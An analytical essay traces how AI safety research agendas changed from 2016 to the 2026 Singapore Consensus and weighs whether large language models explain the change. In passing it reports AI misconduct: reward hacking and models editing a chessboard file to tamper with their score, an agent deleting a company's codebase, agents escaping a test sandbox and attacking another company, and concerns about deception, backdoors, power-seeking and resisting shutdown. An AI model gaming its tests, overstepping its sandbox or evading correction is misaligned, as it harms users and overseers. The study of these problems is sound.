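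The starting point is also very uncertain because there were only 34 papers in 2020. Reclassifying two of them would move a share by about 6 percentage points. If those papers were a random sample from a larger body of work, the true share for interpretability could plausibly be from 40% to 71%. The researchers mark the shares for years with so few papers as unstable.

Part of the shift may come from the classification rules. Adversarial robustness papers count as safety research if they are about language models or agents, but not if they are about ordinary image classifiers. Interpretability papers count even if they study toy models, as long as they give general insight into how models work. So a researcher who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on chatbots in 2025 would be counted only in 2025, despite working on adversarial robustness in both years.

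The 398 papers grouped under "capability control" are all about alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended. The study describes the overall change as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them, but a researcher who trains a model to be honest might not recognise their work in that description.

Over the whole period, the study assigned 113 conference papers to scalable oversight, 14 to scheming and deception, and 11 to tests for dangerous capabilities. The 2021 paper had called for such tests but had no heading for scalable oversight. The count excludes company reports and preprints, where developers publish most of their capability tests. The study also can't show whether work on side effects or safe exploration grew or shrank, because it has no category for either and its classifier tended to treat cautious forms of RL as general machine learning.

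### Why counts cannot show influence

If the number of papers on backdoors doubled after 2021, the yearly counts alone might not show why. Hendrycks and colleagues might have persuaded people to work on backdoors. A striking new attack might have drawn both their attention and everyone else's. Or they might have included a topic in their agenda that was already growing.

Agendas also influence how researchers define safety when they count papers. *Whose Safety?* compares its labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2026), whose broad definition of safety follows the 2021 paper. Of 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, the stricter study labelled only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. When a definition is taken from an agenda, any work on the agenda's topics counts as safety research,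 whether or not the researchers had read the agenda.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's study has a milder version of this problem. They followed citations from 11 papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the agenda by Russell and colleagues, which made research connected to those two easier to find. This probably had little effect on the total, because following citations supplied only about 4% of the papers they considered.

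Individual papers provide better evidence of influence. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for instance, cited the 2016 paper as a reason to work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Such citations aren't conclusive, because researchers sometimes choose a project first and then look for an agenda to justify it. A stronger test would compare the topics on a list with similar topics that were almost included, but agenda writers seldom publish those.

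### The Singapore Consensus

Recent agendas come from much larger groups. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including Hendrycks and Steinhardt, met in Singapore to discuss draft priorities for technical research. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after they are built. Russell and Tegmark helped to plan the report. Its section on development repeats the two questions from 2015: whether designers built the right system, and whether they built it right.

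*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is an update that followed a second meeting, held in May 2026. It added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

| Problem | 2016 paper | 2021 paper | 2025 consensus | 2026 consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Heading | Unintended Consequences | Under specification | Under specification; also under limits on agents |
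| Reward hacking | Heading | Proxy Gaming | Under specification | Under specification; also a problem for testing |
| Scalable oversight | Heading | No heading | Under control | Under control |
| Safe exploration | Heading | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| Distributional shift | Heading | Split among three problems | Under robustness testing | Under red-teaming |
| Interpretability | No heading | No heading | Heading | Heading, under another name |
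| AI for cyber defence | No heading | Heading | Information security, briefly | A priority |

Scalable oversight is the clearest example of an earlier problem returning. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann warned that methods for overseeing very capable systems have uses beyond safety, since developers could use them to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Hendrycks and Mazeika had raised a similar objection to training on human feedback in 2022. The 2026 report also identifies a gap that was not part of the original problem, which is that developers increasingly use AI systems as overseers, though nobody has verified that those overseers are aligned.

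Reward hacking remained a problem and became more prominent. The 2026 report calls it a leading concern among people who design tests for AI systems, because a test result is less trustworthy when the model has found a loophole in the test. Side effects returned as a practical problem. The report cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025 and suggests restricting agents to a sandbox, a closed environment where their mistakes do less damage.

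The organisers tried to include suggestions from many people, so a mention in either report is weak evidence of priority. A missing heading is stronger evidence of low priority, and neither report has a heading for safe exploration. One likely reason is that both reports are mainly about general-purpose AI, while most work on safe exploration concerned robots and other reinforcement learning agents. The 2026 report also explicitly excludes self-driving cars.

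The 2025 report had an item on agent foundations and corrigibility, which means that an agent lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. The main 2026 report has no such item, but a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents includes interruptibility among its ten principles. Leike and colleagues had illustrated that problem nine years earlier with a button in a corridor.

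## Whether large models explain the changes

A common explanation for the differences between the two lists is that GPT-3 and similar models changed what researchers worried about. Around 2016, OpenAI and DeepMind expected progress from agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, so lists of safety problems dealt with what such agents might do to their surroundings. After GPT-3, new abilities came mainly from pretraining on text. Researchers shifted their focus from agents' actions to the models that companies deploy, because a pretrained model may have abilities its developers don't know about, many companies build products on the same model, and some users may be malicious.

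### From simulated worlds to pretraining

OpenAI's history supports the claim about pretraining. In July 2017 Amodei, who had moved there from Google, said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) that OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning across many environments. It had built Universe, a platform where agents could play thousands of browser games. Amodei had wanted to use Universe for safety research, for example by training an agent on one racing game and seeing how it misbehaved in another. He thought the focus on reinforcement learning probably set OpenAI and DeepMind apart from other institutions, so the emphasis on agents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was unusual even at the time.

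In October 2020, five months after publishing GPT-3, OpenAI closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who made the decision, said the team had relied on reinforcement learning and on data it generated itself. He had come to think that pretraining gave a model "100x cheaper IQ points", as Analytics India Magazine reported. The figure is not literal, but the remark shows how one laboratory's priorities had changed.

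OpenAI did not give up reinforcement learning, though. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba says that reinforcement learning works extremely well and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. According to *Bye Bye Bots*, a company representative expected more progress from approaches such as reinforcement learning with human feedback. A language model trained that way still receives a reward, and it can earn that reward without doing what its designers intended. The 2016 problems therefore remained relevant even after pretraining became the source of most abilities.

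Some research on agents had also run into trouble before GPT-3. By mid-2017 OpenAI was moving away from Universe because the games and the learning algorithm were not synchronized, which proved hard to fix. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI wanted to rebuild the same idea in a form better suited to machine learning.

### Older dangers and a wider list

Unknown abilities and widely shared models seem to have become more important with GPT-3, but worries about misuse are older. In 2017 Amodei was already concerned that a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state might deliberately put a safe and very capable system to bad use. He and Steinhardt both co-wrote the 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) cites in its case for anomaly detection. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) therefore left misuse out because it was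 limited to accidents, not because the risk went unnoticed until GPT-3.

Attention also moved only partly away from agents. Alignment has five of the twelve headings in the 2021 paper, more than any other area, and its chapter starts from the prospect that future systems will be more agent-like. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said that the paper focused on "reinforcement learning but also deep learning". Most machine-learning researchers study text or images and never train an agent, and he thought they could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds and simulated robots. The 2021 list is better described as adding subjects than as replacing one with another.

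### The reasons in the 2021 paper

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" presents its list of problems in the abstract as a response to emerging safety challenges, and gives recent large-scale models as its example. But only three of the fourteen motivations in the main text depend heavily on large models. The paper's main examples of emergent capabilities are GPT-3 and CLIP, the honesty problem it describes concerns language models, and the backdoor risk it describes comes largely from scraped data and shared models.

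The case for work on cybersecurity depends partly on large models, because neural networks were quickly learning to write code. But the danger from flaws in ordinary software would have been just as good a reason for this work in 2016.

The other ten motivations are older or more general. The case for Black Swan robustness is based on the Flash Crash and self-driving cars, and the case for adversarial robustness is that attacks were ahead of defences. Anomaly detection and calibration are justified mainly by the needs of human operators. The alignment problems draw on the examples of cobra bounties, the boat race and addictive websites, and the case for better decision-making draws on the Cold War.

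Hendrycks and colleagues gave no reason for dropping scalable oversight or safe exploration, so their paper does not show whether large models were a factor.

Researchers' published reasons may also differ from their real ones. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that he and his colleagues had only hinted at existential risks or had written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He would have liked to discuss at length how anomaly detection could reveal engineered microbes and deceptive AI systems. He valued honesty and detecting hidden functions as ways to prevent a treacherous turn. He also feared that a sufficiently powerful model might do catastrophic harm if an unusual event sent it off course.

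These unpublished reasons concern systems far more capable than GPT-3, and similar fears long predate it. In *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, a Future of Life Institute interview from soon after the 2016 paper appeared, Amodei said he had long known of warnings about machines smarter than humans. He found them thought-provoking but wanted to work on systems that people could already build. The unpublished reasons therefore add little to the case that large models changed the list.

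### What the authors had worked on

People tend to find their own subjects important, so the change of authors between the two lists might explain much of the change in topics.

The references give some support to this. Of the 210 works that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, 24 share an author with their paper. These make up 14 of the 56 works cited under Robustness, 7 of 52 under Monitoring, 3 of 54 under Alignment and none of 29 under Systemic Safety. Carlini worked on six of the 24, four on adversarial attacks and two from 2021 on backdoors. Hendrycks worked on 13, including all three under Alignment, among them the ETHICS benchmark and the "artificial conscience" for text games. In a later talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, he recalled that anomaly detection was the first safety problem he had worked on.

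The authors who left may matter even more. After 2016, Amodei and Christiano both worked on learning from human preferences and on debate, two of the main advances in scalable oversight. Amodei also helped build Safety Gym, the benchmark for safe exploration. He had therefore continued to work on both problems that lost their headings, scalable oversight and safe exploration, but he was not there in 2021 to argue for them. Authorship also affected the first list. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that he had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning in the year before the interview, which helps explain why the 2016 paper has so much about agents.

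Changes in authorship can't explain all the differences between the two lists. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers honesty, calibration and systemic safety, but cites none of its authors' own work on these topics. Steinhardt worked on both lists, and a 2023 summary by Hendrycks names him as one of Hendrycks's two PhD advisers, so the second list did not come from a group of outsiders. Steinhardt had also published on provable defences against adversarial attacks by 2018, which suggests that the interests of researchers who worked on both lists had changed too. And Hendrycks may have invited Carlini because he had already decided to include attacks, in which case the choice of topics influenced the choice of authors.

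### Recruiting the machine-learning field

In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said that safety needed thousands of researchers, and ideally more than a third of the machine-learning field. He wanted to recruit them by offering interesting problems and making safety work prestigious, and he did not expect philosophical arguments to persuade them. The paper avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because many academics would have stopped reading.

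This aim probably influenced the choice of problems as well as the wording. Hendrycks argued that the field would not grow if people concerned with the far future sneered at those who studied adversarial attacks, which matter both now and later. In his talk, he praised backdoor research for the same reason. The appendix to the 2021 paper notes that newcomers may do better working on popular problems that are ready to work on than on neglected ones with no workable approach, which is a good reason to include adversarial robustness despite its low neglectedness score.

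But Amodei and colleagues wanted to reach the same people. Amodei told Wiblin that many machine-learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines that malevolently attack their creators. He wanted to show them that there was ordinary technical work to do, and he thought researchers shouldn't mention AGI constantly. If both papers addressed the same sceptical audience, the audience alone can't explain why their lists differ.

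In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author discussed many of the same areas in a post for readers already concerned about existential risk. This is a better test of whether the academic audience determined the choice of problems, because if it had, the list should have changed for these readers.

The post adds a section on power-averseness, which means training models not to acquire more power than they need. The 2021 paper mentions power-seeking only in passing, under Unintended Consequences. The post also gives transparency its own section and counts honesty as part of alignment. But the four areas stayed the same, and the post's four alignment problems do not include scalable oversight or safe exploration. Writing for academics therefore explains why the 2021 paper says so little about power, but probably not why those two problems no longer have their own headings.

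Hendrycks also received conflicting advice from well-informed colleagues, some of whom thought certain alignment problems were unimportant while others thought the same problems were the most critical. He and his co-authors responded by trying to include most research directions, which partly explains why the list grew from five problems to twelve. This attempt at broad coverage also makes the absence of scalable oversight harder to understand.

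### Mature fields and stalled methods

Research on adversarial robustness grew greatly between the two lists. By 2022, according to Hendrycks and his co-author, one paper on the subject had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had just over 1,000. Researchers had standard attacks, shared benchmarks and a long record of broken defences. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues could treat the subject as one source of ideas about reward hacking. Five years later, it would have been odd for a list aimed at machine-learning researchers to omit it, even if GPT-3 had never been built.

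Other lines of work had slowed. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that inverse reinforcement learning, once very popular, had become neglected, perhaps because it was hard to make progress on. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers from someone's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. One difficulty is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who takes the stairs every day may want exercise or dislike lifts. The 2021 paper kept the goal under the heading Value Learning, but it relied much more on models that learn about values from text.

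Hendrycks and his co-author also wrote in their 2022 post that sequential decision-making, where each action affects later choices, was less developed than other parts of machine learning. This is a plausible reason for researchers to put less effort into side effects and safe exploration, since both concern agents that act over time.

Large models may have made these methods look worse than they were. A line of research that improves slowly seems stalled when a related one improves quickly, and students and funding tend to move to the faster one. The two explanations for the changes, stalled methods and large models, therefore partly overlap.

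Large models could also have affected the list by solving some problems without help from safety researchers. In his talk, Hendrycks compared a safety paper that merely uses ten times as much data to a researcher making noise while waiting for models to grow. He preferred to work on properties that would not improve much with size. The 2022 post applies this standard to each problem and finds, for instance, that general progress in AI barely helps with adversarial robustness. A researcher who had watched GPT-3 improve with size would have had good reason to choose problems that size would not do much to solve. This might help explain even the parts of the list with older motivations, but Hendrycks set out the standard in detail only after the list was published.

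### Changes that came before GPT-3

GPT-3 can't have caused a change that was already under way before 2020. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* names adversarial examples, uncertainty estimation and interpretability as relevant to alignment, but barely covers them because its author had not been following those fields. Their relevance was therefore known before GPT-3, and whether a topic appeared on a list depended partly on who compiled it.

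The references in the 2021 paper provide another check. The table gives the number of works cited for each problem in Robustness and Monitoring, and how many of them date from before 2020.

| Problem | Works cited | From before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Anomaly detection | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 36 | 21 (58%) |
| Black Swans and tail risks | 20 | 11 (55%) |
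| Honesty | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Emergent capabilities | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Backdoors | 14 | 3 (21%) |

The three problems most closely tied to large models have the newest literature, which fits the explanation. However, the numbers are so small that a single work moves the share for honesty by 17 percentage points. Recent references also don't prove that a problem is new. A 2017 work on backdoors has "machine learning model supply chain" in its title, so researchers were worrying about people reusing compromised models well before GPT-3.

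By his own recollection, Hendrycks began gathering ideas for the paper about five years before it appeared, around the time of the 2016 list, so GPT-3 can't have been the starting point. But he also said it took about a year to reorient after GPT-3. That remark is the best direct evidence that large models changed the paper's list, because it comes from the lead author soon after the event. He did not say which problems the reorientation affected.

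### After language models became agents

If researchers dropped problems because the most capable models no longer acted in the world, they should have taken those problems up again when developers began using reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. Scalable oversight and safe exploration provide the clearest test because they were the only problems that had lost their headings.

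Scalable oversight returned too early to fit this account. Bowman and colleagues revived the term in 2022, before agents were in wide use. Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors is also a problem whether or not the model takes actions.

Safe exploration has not returned to the same extent, and the 2026 agenda by Casper and Mindermann still has no heading for it. This counts against the idea that it disappeared only because models had stopped acting. It fits better with the idea that a pretrained model needs less dangerous trial and error. Developers can also let a language model practise in an isolated computer environment, where most mistakes do little damage. That isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, so safe exploration may become prominent again.

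Side effects and reward hacking were still on research agendas in 2021, but with different examples, and the 2016 examples have since become relevant again. Agents that delete a user's files are much more like the 2016 robot that breaks a vase than the 2021 website that maximises clicks. Models that edit the file storing a chessboard fit the risk described in the 2016 paper, that an agent might tamper with its score. Both 2016 descriptions became more useful once language models began to take actions, which moderately supports the view that the type of system influences which problems researchers notice.

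### How much large models explain

The table gives the most likely causes of each change, and how confident one can be that large models were a main cause.

| Change | Most likely causes | Confidence in large models as a main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent capabilities added | Surprises from GPT-3 and CLIP | High |
| Honesty added | False but fluent text from language models; fear of deception | High |
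| Backdoors added | Scraped data and shared models; Carlini's research | Medium |
| ML for Cybersecurity added | Models that write code; a decision to cover more than accidents | Medium |
| Safe exploration dropped | Less need for dangerous trial and error; slow progress; Amodei's absence | Medium |
| Three headings on human values added | Hendrycks's research; doubts about the goals companies choose | Low to medium |
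| Distributional shift split | The authors' specialities; concern about extreme events | Low |
| Adversarial Robustness added | A mature field; the authors' specialities | Low |
| Informed Decision Making added | Concern about how institutions behave in a crisis | Low |
| Side effects widened | No satisfactory baseline; harm from recommendation systems | Low |
| Reward hacking renamed | A preference for more general vocabulary | Low |
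| Scalable oversight dropped | A different division of the subject; the absence of Amodei and Christiano | Very low |

The rating for human values is a compromise because language models did little to put the topic on the list but made it much easier to study. MIRI's 2014 agenda already included teaching machines what people value, and the 2021 paper does not justify that goal by reference to large models. But the ETHICS benchmark tests a model's judgments of short stories, so the model must be able to read them.

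If large models had determined which problems received headings in the 2021 list, scalable oversight should have been one of the first to get one, but it had none. GPT-3 could produce far more text than people had time to check, and OpenAI published its experiment on summarising whole books in the same month as the list.
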